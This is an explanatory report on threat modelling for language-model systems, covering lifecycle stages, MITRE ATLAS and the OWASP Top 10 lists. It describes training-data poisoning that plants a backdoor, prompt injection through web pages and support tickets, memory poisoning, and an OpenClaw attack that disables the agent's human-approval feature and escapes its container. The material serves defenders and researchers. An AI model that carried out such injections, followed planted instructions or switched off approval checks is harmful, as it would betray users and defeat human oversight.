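A corrupt evaluator in the second activity need not write anything. The evaluator sees two responses, one that asks for the password and one that refuses to, and marks the first as better. Both responses may have come from the model, and a reviewer would expect a set of comparisons to include some bad responses. To find the wrong choice, the developer could give the same pair to several evaluators and look for one who keeps disagreeing with the rest. A person who trains the reward model could instead build a backdoor into the scores.

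The two cases therefore involve different artifacts (instruction pairs in one, rankings and a reward model in the other), different people and different useful controls. If a team lists "poisoning of fine-tuning data" as a single threat and responds only by reviewing the text, the rankings remain unprotected.

The example also shows that applying the rule takes a lot of judgement. Curators and evaluators are both insiders, so the broad class of threat actor doesn't change between the two stages. But within alignment, evaluators and reward-model trainers are different people who handle different artifacts, and Vassilev and colleagues draw reward modelling and reinforcement learning as separate steps. The same reasoning could justify splitting alignment further. Batzolis and colleagues call their rule a heuristic and accept that they may have divided some stages too little.

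### One poisoned page

An example shows what dividing the lifecycle into stages adds. An attacker might buy a lapsed domain that appears on a published list of training pages, then fill the page with text that links an invented product name to praise for a fraudulent payment site. The attacker hopes that any model trained on the page will recommend the site whenever the name is mentioned. A real attack would probably need more than one page, though Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoning a relatively small share of a dataset can be enough.

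At the sourcing stage, the attacker is an outsider and the exposed artifact is a web page. If the publisher of the list recorded a cryptographic hash of each page (a short fingerprint that changes when the content does), the developer can compare it with the download and reject an altered page. This check fails if the attacker already owned the page when the publisher made the list. Filtering during preprocessing may catch the text, but poisoned data is hard to find in a very large collection.

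Pre-training then spreads the page's influence across the weights, so deleting the page from the dataset no longer removes that influence from the model. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, "if at all", so it requires them to document where public training data came from. The record should include the address of each scraped page and the time of collection. When somebody later reports the domain, the developer can at least check whether the page was in the data.

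The backdoor may survive supervised fine-tuning and alignment. Evaluators and red teams will notice it only if they try the product name. The developer then packages and signs the model. The valid signature proves that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but the file already contained the backdoor.

During distribution, the model goes to a registry or to the supplier's own servers. A bill of materials listing the datasets and components may accompany it. Even an accurate list can fail to reveal the attack, because it names the dataset but doesn't show that the attacker changed one page within it.

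In the application layer, a bank customer asks about the product. The assistant recommends the fraudulent site in polite, ordinary language, which a filter for abusive output would let through. The customer likes the clear answer and gives it a good rating.

If the developer uses highly rated conversations for further training, the answer returns to the sourcing stage. Its recorded origin would be "customer feedback" rather than the attacker's domain, so a search for that domain would miss it. An attacker with an ordinary account could also skip the web page and rate harmful answers highly.

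Batzolis and colleagues warn about this feedback loop but divide it between feedback collection, data sourcing and the LLMOps sub-stage that integrates human feedback. Their own rule gives good reason to treat it as a separate stage, because it lets end users, who otherwise control only what they type, affect the training data. ETSI addresses the loop more directly by requiring anyone who revises a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning to repeat the checks on the data.

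### Who answers for which stage

A poisoned page passes through several organisations, so Batzolis and colleagues also asked where rules and responsibilities apply. They took provisions from NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard to which organisations can be certified. They assigned each provision to the stage where the activity it covers takes place. They classed it as decision-shaping if it affects choices such as which data to use, or evidence-producing if it calls for documents, logs or reports.

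Thirty-three provisions belong to particular layers. Ten of the 11 in the data and model layers shape decisions, while all 22 later ones, starting at the boundary between model and distribution, produce evidence. Batzolis and colleagues conclude that an organisation could satisfy every later requirement without anyone outside having checked its early choices, which are difficult or impossible to reverse once training is complete.

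Responsibility changes hands at three points between the layers.

1. **Data to model.** The data team gives the model developers its provenance records, bias assessments, consent documents and summaries of the training data. No outside body checks that these are complete before the developers rely on them.
2. **Model to distribution.** The provider formally releases the model, with technical documentation and, where the law requires it, a declaration of conformity. Batzolis and colleagues consider this the most consequential handoff, because the provider now becomes answerable to regulators and any gap in the documents passes down the chain.
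3. **Distribution to application.** The deployer becomes responsible for human oversight, logging and telling users that they are dealing with AI. The provider must still monitor the product and cooperate over incidents.

In the poisoned-page example, the bank is responsible to its customers for a recommendation whose cause lies three handoffs back. It can produce a complete log of the conversation but has no way to inspect the page.

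The general pattern is plausible, but the counts deserve some caution. Batzolis and colleagues print only what they call a representative excerpt of the mapping, without the class of each provision, so a reader can't repeat the count. The classification also seems inconsistent. They describe the AI Act's obligations on general-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55) as evidence-producing, but two of these, a summary of training data and adversarial testing, are among the provisions for the data and model layers. If both produce evidence, at most nine of the 11 can shape decisions, though the pattern would still hold at nine against 22.

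A more serious problem is how Batzolis and colleagues define the classes. Their examples of decision-shaping are data selection, alignment strategy and capability boundaries, which all belong to the early layers, so the finding partly follows from the definition. It also depends on where each activity is placed in the lifecycle. They assign human oversight to the application layer and count it as evidence-producing, whereas ETSI puts it in the design phase because developers have to build in the means for a person to intervene. ETSI also asks for a good deal of evidence early on, including an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts. The imbalance may therefore reflect the three chosen documents more than AI governance as a whole.

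Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is interpretive and that other analysts might move some provisions to neighbouring stages, but they expect the main pattern to hold. Nobody can tell whether it does until a second team has classified the full list independently.

### Are 53 units worth the trouble?

The stages have a similar weakness, because Batzolis and colleagues combined them from earlier lifecycles, security research and governance documents without testing them on a working system. They match three kinds of attack to stages, but present these matches as illustrations, not validation. For example, they place attacks through files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face somewhere between packaging and distribution. A companion study is supposed to map known security concerns to the stages.

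The scheme could be tested by giving one team the 32 stages and another team ETSI's five phases, having both analyse the same system, and counting the threats each finds. Mapping more attacks to the stages would be a weaker test, because a scheme with 32 stages is fairly likely to have room for them. It would also help to know whether two analysts who apply the boundary rule separately draw the same boundaries.

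The account of the LLMOps part gives some reason to doubt it. Batzolis and colleagues say in their method description that six sub-stages appear in at least two of their three main sources and that they added four to fill gaps, but they later give the figures as seven and three. They define a gap-filling sub-stage as one that none of the three sources names, yet their table shows one source naming all three. The total is 12 either way, and these slips don't harm a bank's security, but they do suggest that the categories are less firm than the numbering makes them look.

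If a team spent half an hour on each of the 53 units, one pass would take more than 26 hours, not including time for fixes. Batzolis and colleagues recognise this workload as the model's most fundamental limitation and propose that organisations adopt the model in three tiers.

- Tier 1 uses only the four layers and the three handoffs, to show people where their responsibilities lie.
- Tier 2 adds the 13 newly separated stages to whatever framework the organisation already has.
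- Tier 3 adopts all 32 stages and the LLMOps sub-stages, once the organisation has more experience with security.

They add that an organisation that skips a stage keeps the risk that stage was meant to address, but that the lifecycle model at least makes the omission visible.

The tiers only partly answer the objection about effort. Tier 1 takes little effort because it gives up the fine distinctions that justify the model, and it would merge supervised fine-tuning and alignment again. Tier 2 seems to offer the best balance of effort and detail, since a team can check in an afternoon whether its current threat model mentions each of the 13 items. The tiers also depend on an organisation's maturity, but its position in the supply chain seems to matter more. A very experienced bank that only rents a model gains little from studying nine stages of model development that it cannot influence.

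### When the system keeps changing

Batzolis and colleagues describe their four layers as a sequential pipeline with a loop at the end, but developers of language-model applications rarely follow that order. The pipeline puts red teaming after signing, so a developer who fixes what the red team finds has to package and sign the model again. RAND's lifecycle diagram has arrows going back and forth between pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation.

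After launch, the stages follow this order even less closely. In one week, while the assistant remains in "operation", the supplier may replace the model, the bank's engineers may reword the system prompt, and another department may connect a new tool. Polemi and Praça warned in 2023 that an evaluation against a fixed set of requirements can quickly become outdated, and called for risk management throughout the lifecycle.

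If the new tool makes payments, a stranger who can put a document into the bank's collection may now be able to move money, whereas previously the worst outcome was a misleading answer. The existing threat model is then out of date, even though nobody has retrained the model and the system has not entered a new stage.

ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to repeat threat modelling whenever a new setting or configuration option raises security risks, at any point in the lifecycle, although its glossary defines threat modelling as something done during design and development. Under the standard, developers should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again, and they should log changes to system prompts. ETSI doesn't define "major", so a supplier's description of a change as minor could be disputed.

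System prompts also fit awkwardly into the 32 stages. Batzolis and colleagues put prompt management among the LLMOps sub-stages, so a team that adopted only the four layers would have no stage for system prompts, which are probably the part of the system it edits most often.

The boundary rule is more useful than the list of stages for deciding when a change requires a new analysis. For any change, a team can ask whether it alters who can reach the system, what they can reach, or how they can reach it. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt normally alters none of these. Connecting the payment tool alters what an outsider can reach, and letting the supplier train on conversations alters what a customer can reach. Either change requires a new analysis, even if no stage has ended.

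### What a buyer can control

A firm that only buys access to a model may still have duties in the early stages, because ETSI's definitions allow one organisation to hold more than one role. A "System Operator" deploys or maintains a system, while a "Developer" creates or adapts a model or a system. A bank that writes a system prompt and connects tools to a rented model has arguably adapted a system, so some of a developer's duties may apply to it. If the system searches the bank's own documents, the bank is also likely to be a "Data Custodian", ETSI's term for whoever controls the permissions and integrity of data that the system uses.

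The next table applies the four layers to that bank. The division is an illustration, and a contract could shift some of the entries.

| Layer | What the bank can do | What it must largely take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Ask where the training data came from and read any published summary | The training data itself |
| Model | Run its own evaluations and hire a red team | That alignment was sound and that no backdoor remains |
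| Distribution | Choose a fixed version, if the supplier offers one, and test updates in advance | That the model it tested is the model the supplier runs |
| Application | Restrict tools and documents, check inputs and outputs, keep logs | That the supplier keeps different customers' data apart |

The last entry is there because suppliers often serve many customers from the same machines. Researchers have shown that one customer's prompts can leak to another through a shared cache, which stores intermediate results for reuse.

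Because the bank buys access to the model over the internet, it also lacks a control it would have if it downloaded the weights. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for any model components they make available so that recipients can verify them, but the bank receives only answers and has no file to check.

A bank can still do a good deal before signing a contract. ETSI requires operators to assess the AI-specific risks of outside components and to repeat evaluations on released models they intend to use. If they choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model, they have to justify the decision in writing and add controls to compensate. ETSI also recommends that developers help operators prepare for changes, for instance by offering early access to a new model or an interface with version numbers. The bank could make these recommendations a condition of purchase.

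The bank has the most control over the application layer. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm if an attacker controls the model's output. This protects the bank even if it never learns whether the model has a backdoor. To guard against the poisoned page, the bank could let the assistant recommend payment sites only from a list that bank staff maintain. The model might still produce the fraudulent address, but the application would not show it to the customer.

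The bank also controls part of the retirement stage. Batzolis and colleagues point out that access keys may keep working after a model is retired, and that an attacker can register the model's abandoned name and wait for software to request it. The bank can revoke its keys, remove the old name from its code, and delete the document index and any logs it no longer needs. It has to ask the supplier to delete any copies of the conversations on the supplier's servers.

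## Listing attacker behaviour: MITRE ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS lists what attackers do to AI systems in roughly the order they do it, from researching a target to damaging it, rather than by stage of the system's lifecycle. ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks.

### Tactics, techniques and cases

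The ATLAS website presents the framework as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, which is a goal the attacker has, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that goal. Some techniques are divided into narrower sub-techniques. Under reconnaissance, for example, an attacker may search open technical databases, and there are separate sub-techniques for journals, preprint repositories and companies' technical blogs.

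Version 5.1.0 of the catalogue's data file, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, has 16 tactics. Fourteen of them refer to a matching tactic in ATT&CK, such as persistence (keeping access after a restart or a changed password) and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). The other two exist only in ATLAS:

- **AI model access** covers how close the attacker can get to the model, from using a product that contains it to knowing everything about its internals.
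- **AI attack staging** covers preparing an attack on the model, for instance by training a copy of it to practise on. An attacker can do some of this work offline, which makes it hard for the victim to prevent.

The September 2025 edition of ATLAS contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). ATT&CK is much larger, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its section on company networks as of October 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS borrows only the ordinary ATT&CK techniques needed for its case studies, so a team can't use it in place of ATT&CK.

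MITRE also publishes the whole catalogue as a single text file that programs can read. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* explains the layout, in which tactics, techniques and mitigations belong to the matrix and case studies form a separate list. Each technique has a permanent identifier (prompt injection is AML.T0051), a description, the tactics it serves and any equivalent in ATT&CK. Two companies can therefore report the same attack under the same identifier, and a tool like ThreatFinderAI can look up entries automatically.

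A case study breaks one attack into steps and gives each step a tactic, a technique and a short description of what the attacker did. Since MITRE (2021) changed the website in October 2021, the page for each technique has shown examples from these steps. A reader can start with a technique and see how somebody used it, or start with a case and look up its techniques.

### From fooled classifiers to hijacked agents

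ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Assess* reports that the project's stated aim was to describe attacks on machine learning in a form that security analysts already knew from ATT&CK. MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021).

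Many of the early cases involved classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In one that CyberDefenders describes, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that decided whether to approve requests for cloud resources. Without touching the model's code, the team sent it enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs that it misjudged, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ATT&CK had no category for the team's experiments on its own copy, which ATLAS covers under AI attack staging.

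MITRE added prompt injection to ATLAS to cover attacks on language models. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* distinguishes the direct and indirect forms and adds a triggered one, in which a user's action or a system event sets off the malicious prompt. ATLAS files the technique under execution, the tactic for getting malicious code to run, which is reasonable because injected text can act as a command.

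MITRE extended its coverage of agents in the September 2025 edition. It added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, including a set on agents developed with Zenity, which sells agent security. One new technique, AI agent context poisoning, is planting text that will influence the agent later, either in a single conversation thread or in the memory that the agent keeps between conversations. Others cover changing an agent's configuration, stealing the passwords stored in it, and sending data out through the agent's own tools. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The new name fits better because an attacker can misuse a tool without compromising it, by getting the agent to call it.

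### One click on a link

In early 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated four attacks on OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can act without constant supervision. In one, a security researcher showed that a victim who clicked a single link could lose control of the whole machine. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution* reproduces the ATLAS record, which has nine steps, including two under resource development, the tactic for preparing an attack. The table follows the attack from the click onwards. The last column is a judgement about each step and is not part of the record.

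| What happens | Tactic | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The victim clicks, and a script on the researcher's page runs in the browser | Execution | No |
| The script opens OpenClaw's control page in the background and directs it to the researcher's server; the page does not check the address and sends its access token there | Credential access | No |
| The script connects to OpenClaw's gateway from the victim's own browser, which gets round a rule that only the same computer may connect | Defence evasion | No |
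| The script logs in to the gateway with the stolen token | Privilege escalation | No |
| The script turns off the feature that asks the user to approve dangerous commands | Defence evasion | Yes |
| The script makes the agent run commands directly on the computer, not inside an isolated container | Privilege escalation | Partly |

The remaining step is a second entry under execution. MITRE's summary ends with the attacker running commands on the victim's machine.

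None of the steps in this table involves deceiving the language model. The first four exploit a web page that accepts an address without checking it, an ordinary software flaw with an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. The fifth step is specific to agents because it involves the approval feature, which exists to let a person stop the agent. The sixth is partly specific to agents, since attackers escaped from containers long before agents existed, but here the agent has a setting that lets them out. Because OpenClaw is designed to run commands, the bug gave attackers control of the computer, whereas a similar bug in a note-taking program might have exposed the user's notes.

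The model plays a much larger part in another of the four cases. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer put hidden instructions on a web page. When OpenClaw read the page, the instructions imitated the markers that the software uses to control the model, and the model called a tool that can run any command. The resulting script planted further instructions in the agent's future system prompts, and the attacker could then send new orders from a remote server. A team would have had to test for prompt injection to find this problem and test the web interface to find the one-click attack. *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk for NIST (Liaghati, 2025), also included real attacks on the systems that host AI rather than on the model.

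The one-click record also shows that the columns of the matrix are only a rough sequence. The attack goes from defence evasion to privilege escalation, then back to defence evasion and to privilege escalation again. The case study gives the true order, and a team that reads the matrix strictly from left to right may expect attacks to follow the columns more closely than they do.

Some of the labels also fit loosely. The data file defines defence evasion as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, but turning off an approval message does not hide anything from such software. ATT&CK now has a better category for this step, because in April 2026 MITRE split its defence evasion tactic into stealth and defence impairment (*Updates*, 2026). CyberDefenders' list of the tactics in the May 2026 edition of ATLAS still includes the undivided defence evasion tactic, so a team that reports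 attacks in both catalogues has to decide for itself which ATT&CK tactic applies.

### How much evidence a technique has

Every technique gets the same amount of space in the matrix, whether criminals use it regularly or a single laboratory has demonstrated it once. In September 2025, MITRE added a Technique Maturity field to distinguish such cases. The examples in the table come from version 5.1.0.

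| Level | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | Reading a company's technical blogs for details of its AI |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system | Searching preprint repositories for the same purpose |
| Realised | An attacker used it in a real incident against an AI system | Scanning a victim's systems |

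The level describes the evidence MITRE has that a technique has been used in attacks on AI, and one incident is enough to make one "realised". It doesn't measure how difficult the technique is, how often it succeeds or how much damage it does. This is why the first example is "feasible" even though anyone can read a company's blog.

A technique can also have a higher level than its sub-techniques. Acquiring public AI artifacts is rated realised, while its two sub-techniques, collecting datasets and collecting models, are rated only demonstrated. A team that looks up only the general technique might wrongly conclude that MITRE has recorded a real incident in which attackers collected a victim's datasets.

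*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users display techniques by level. A team with a week to check a running system can sensibly start with the realised techniques. A team designing a product that will be in use for five years has good reason to keep the feasible ones as well, since some of them will probably move up a level in that time.

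The catalogue's agent techniques are largely at the middle level, "demonstrated". MITRE's OpenClaw report groups the relevant techniques under ten maturity labels, of which eight are "demonstrated", two are "realised" and none is "feasible". MITRE concludes that the techniques are fairly mature, which is true in that they work on real products, but researchers carried out all four of the attacks behind the report. For OpenClaw, at least, the matrix mainly records what defenders have shown to be possible, and CyberDefenders overstates the evidence when it calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems".

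Criminals can start using a technique soon after researchers demonstrate it, so a team that puts off a problem because it is only a demonstration may have very little time to respond. On 26 January 2026, researchers showed that a poisoned "skill", a package that extends OpenClaw, could run code on the computers of people who installed it. They exploited flaws in the site that distributes skills to make the package look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that in February the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found malicious skills that posed as ordinary automation packages and carried backdoors and password-stealing software.

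MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for the likelihood of an attack in the real world. This works better for attacks that are easy to detect. A victim usually notices when an agent deletes files, but may never notice that somebody copied a model through ordinary-looking queries or poisoned one page of its training data. Victims can't report attacks they haven't detected, so hard-to-detect attacks are likely to stay at "demonstrated" even if criminals use them.

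### Hunting, detection and emulation

Arranging an attack as a series of steps is most useful to people who defend running systems. In threat hunting, analysts search their records for intrusions that set off no alarm. If they find that somebody has turned off OpenClaw's approval feature, the case study suggests looking for a token stolen earlier and for commands run later on the computer itself. A team planning detection can go through the same steps in advance and check which ones its logs would record. CyberDefenders claims that most teams have gaps in how they monitor the model, such as not logging queries in a way that would reveal someone copying it. This is plausible, but CyberDefenders cites no survey to support it.

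Comparing attacks can also show which techniques they share. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, explains that MITRE drew the four OpenClaw attacks as one flow to look for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The common ones were prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools, and changes to its configuration. A defence at one of these points could block several attack routes. However, four attacks reported within ten days are a small sample, and they reflect what researchers chose to examine. MITRE also had no mitigation for configuration changes at the time. It marked configuration changes, malicious links and escapes to the host computer as "still under investigation", and these three techniques cover much of the one-click attack.

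Emulation repeats an attacker's known steps against a system to see whether the defences hold. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research programme that companies join as members, has worked on this since 2024 in its Secure AI project. Sixteen organisations contributed, including Microsoft, Siemens and several banks. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project produced guidance and a structure for playbooks, which are scripts that carry out an attack automatically. The first scenarios use prompt injection against a company's chatbot, and the tester can choose which model to attack. The bank with the rented model could therefore run the same attack again whenever its supplier replaces the model.

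In May 2026, the code and the plugins for Caldera, MITRE's existing tool for emulating attacks on networks, were still awaiting public release. A chatbot scenario is also much simpler than the attacks on OpenClaw, where the damage came from a chain of steps.

There is some evidence that an attacker's position in this sequence indicates their skill. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and matched their owners' actions to ATT&CK. These people were attacking with AI rather than attacking AI systems, but the method is the same. The least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor indicator of skill. The stage of the attack was a better one. While 560 of the accounts used AI to prepare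 for an attack, for instance by writing malware, only 54 used it for lateral movement (moving through a network after breaking in). Higher-risk attackers tended to concentrate on demanding techniques of this kind. Anthropic assigned the risk scores itself and included only accounts with enough detail to assess, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

Step-by-step detection also assumes that the defender has time to act between steps. The one-click attack takes milliseconds, so an analyst will read an alert about the stolen token only after the attacker controls the computer. For an attack this fast, the list of steps is more useful for deciding what to block automatically.

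### Where the order of attack is a poor guide

The tactics give a manager little help in deciding which team should deal with a threat. AI attack staging, for example, includes training a copy of the target model, poisoning the target model, and crafting deceptive inputs. An attacker can train the copy on their own computer, where neither the bank nor its supplier can stop it. Poisoning is a problem for whoever trains the model, and deceptive inputs are a problem for whoever runs the application, so the bank and its supplier both have work under this one tactic.

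ATLAS attaches lifecycle stages to mitigations. In PromptRiskDB's copy of the prompt injection record, for instance, the mitigation of logging the AI system's activity is tagged "deployment" and "monitoring and maintenance". This tells a team when to apply a control, but the team still has to work out when the attack could happen. Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft NIST taxonomy with the same title as the one by Vassilev and colleagues, is better suited to working that out because it classifies attacks by lifecycle stage as well as by the attacker's goals.

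The ATLAS matrix does not cover accidents. Every tactic in version 5.1.0 describes something "the adversary" is doing. Help Net Security reports a case from the security company Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop with no attacker involved. It made more than 15,000 calls to an outside service in under an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted the company's transactions. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat includes accidents, so a threat model based on it should have covered this one. A team working only from ATLAS might still have set a spending limit to stop an attacker from exhausting its budget, and that limit would also have stopped the loop.

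ATLAS also leaves out retirement, for a similar reason. Its last tactic is impact, the damage the attacker does, and no column prompts a team to think about a system it is about to switch off. If an attacker takes over a retired model's abandoned name, MITRE can record that as a supply chain compromise, but the bank needs a reminder of the risk before it switches the model off.

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* combines ATLAS with data flow diagrams. It begins by listing the components it covers, including the gateway, the connections to messaging services and the marketplace for skills. The list links each threat to a part of the product, which the ATLAS matrix alone doesn't do.

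## Listing and ranking risks: the OWASP Top 10 lists

MITRE ATLAS records what attackers do, but apart from its maturity labels it gives a team little help in deciding what to work on first. OWASP, the software-security foundation, publishes short ranked lists to help teams set those priorities. It released the third and current edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications in August 2026, and a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Neither list has legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, reports that auditors and large customers treat OWASP's material as a baseline.

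### The ten entries

An entry describes a risk, gives attack scenarios and suggests mitigations, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Its identifier includes the year, as in LLM03:2026, because the numbers change between editions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP has moved the links to other frameworks from the entries to an appendix. The appendix is a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one catalogue to those of another, and covers nine frameworks, including ATLAS.

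The descriptions in the table mostly follow Respan's account.

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, including instructions hidden in images or audio |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data that reaches an unauthorised channel, such as an answer, a log, a tool call or the timing of a response |
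| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised or misdescribed models, datasets, add-ons and conversion tools |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Corruption at any point where data enters the system, including fine-tuning that strips out safety behaviour |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that causes outages or huge bills, or lets somebody copy the model through queries |
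| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong or unsupported output that a person or a program believes and acts on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Extraction of the system prompt, tool descriptions or other text not meant for the user |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attacks on the similarity search that decides which text the model sees |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing the model's output to a browser, database or other program without checking it |

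Some of these risks are easy to confuse. If the bank's assistant quotes the wrong mortgage fee, that is misinformation. If it writes a script that the bank's web page runs in a customer's browser, that is improper output handling, because the fault lies in how the page used the output. Vector and embedding weaknesses, unlike prompt injection, can cause harm even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. For example, when several customers' documents share one search index with poor access rules, an ordinary question can retrieve another customer's contract.

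Misinformation and unbounded consumption can occur without an attacker, so the list covers some accidents that ATLAS leaves out. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill in a loop would count as unbounded consumption.

The entries also describe different parts of an incident. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP arranges them in three rings. Prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning are ways into a system. Excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling make an attack worse once it is inside. Disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation are the resulting damage.

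A single attack can fall under three entries. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a Japanese technical column, reproduces an example from OWASP's prompt injection entry in which an outsider plants text in a support ticket or similar channel. The user's model reads the text and, using its own more powerful credentials, copies out a database that the outsider could not have reached directly. The attack is prompt injection in terms of how the attacker got in, excessive agency in terms of why the model could reach the database, and sensitive information disclosure in terms of what the company lost. This overlap makes it hard to count incidents by entry.

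### What moved since 2025

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third. The Japanese column reports that OWASP added little to the entry's text, and concludes that a risk people had already described began to occur in practice. In an OWASP press release (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

Unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti and Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) both call the climb just described the biggest on the list. The entry now stresses the difference between what a request costs the attacker and what it costs the owner. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because a single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026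 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes the rise to practitioners' growing worry about cost, while Superblocks attributes it to the incident data, and the published order is compatible with either explanation.

Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the entry. It now includes control codes that a terminal executes when it displays the model's text, and programs that automatically load any link in an answer, which an attacker can use to send data out. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped only because everything above it had become more urgent. He may be right, but the ranking can't confirm it, because the entry would also have fallen if the risk had shrunk. The change in position is not a reason for a team that checks its outputs properly to stop.

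OWASP renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" because the system prompt is only part of what an application hides from its users. The bank's assistant also receives descriptions of its tools, and an attacker who reads them learns which actions to target. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this text. According to SC Media, that means keeping passwords and access tokens out of the text and never relying on it as the only control on who may do what.

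OWASP expanded existing categories instead of adding new ones. It put attacks through images and audio under prompt injection, model-file substitution under supply chain, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. Respan explains that thin new categories would have fragmented the list. A team comparing only the category titles in the two editions would notice one renamed entry and some reordering, but might miss that several familiar categories now cover more.

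### The list for agents

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications ranks risks that arise when AI systems act autonomously. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the list's first edition to 9 December 2025 and names goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents among the risks. Superblocks also names cascading failures, where one agent's error spreads to others.

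OWASP's project leads divide the two lists by the model's role. The LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application. Help Net Security reports that the leads assign a risk to the agentic list once the model has tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions, and effects on other systems.

This distinction is hard to apply. Excessive agency is third on the list for components, yet it mostly concerns tools and permissions, which turn a component into an actor. The 2026 prompt injection entry also has much new material on agents, including the support-ticket example. OWASP seems to accept the overlap, since the entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption now cross-reference the agentic list.

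Suppose a stranger's document contains an instruction for the bank's assistant to forward a customer's statement. On the LLM list, this is prompt injection leading to disclosure, with excessive agency if the assistant had no need to send email. On the agentic list, it is goal hijacking and perhaps tool misuse. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal project that compares catalogues, likewise matches prompt injection in the 2025 edition of the LLM list to "Agent Goal Hijack", and poisoning and vector weaknesses to "Memory & Context Poisoning".

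The two lists overlap, so a team that uses both will record some threats twice. The duplicates are harmless if the team merges them before counting. The agentic list is useful mainly for finding failures that build up over several steps or agents, which are hard to find from an entry about one model's input or output. Ranks can't be compared across the lists, so two risks ranked third may not be equally serious.

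### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions were based entirely on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read them and that 6,639 of the records, or 86%, had enough detail to sort.

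The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leads call the list "a consensus product" and did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment. They say a one-quarter weight is enough to move an entry by a "tier" when the vote and the incident data differ sharply.

The example below is invented. It scores five risks from 0 to 10 on each measure and combines them as 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

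| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Combined score | Place by vote alone | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 1 | 7.375 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Risk A, which resembles prompt injection, comes first despite having the fewest incidents of the five. With these weights, a risk stays ahead of a rival as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in incidents. A leads B by 2.5 points in the vote and trails by 6 in incidents, so its lead exceeds the 2 points it needs. Risk E resembles misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. Including incidents moves E up one place, but it has too few votes to come first.

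### Could an average of ranks give the published order?

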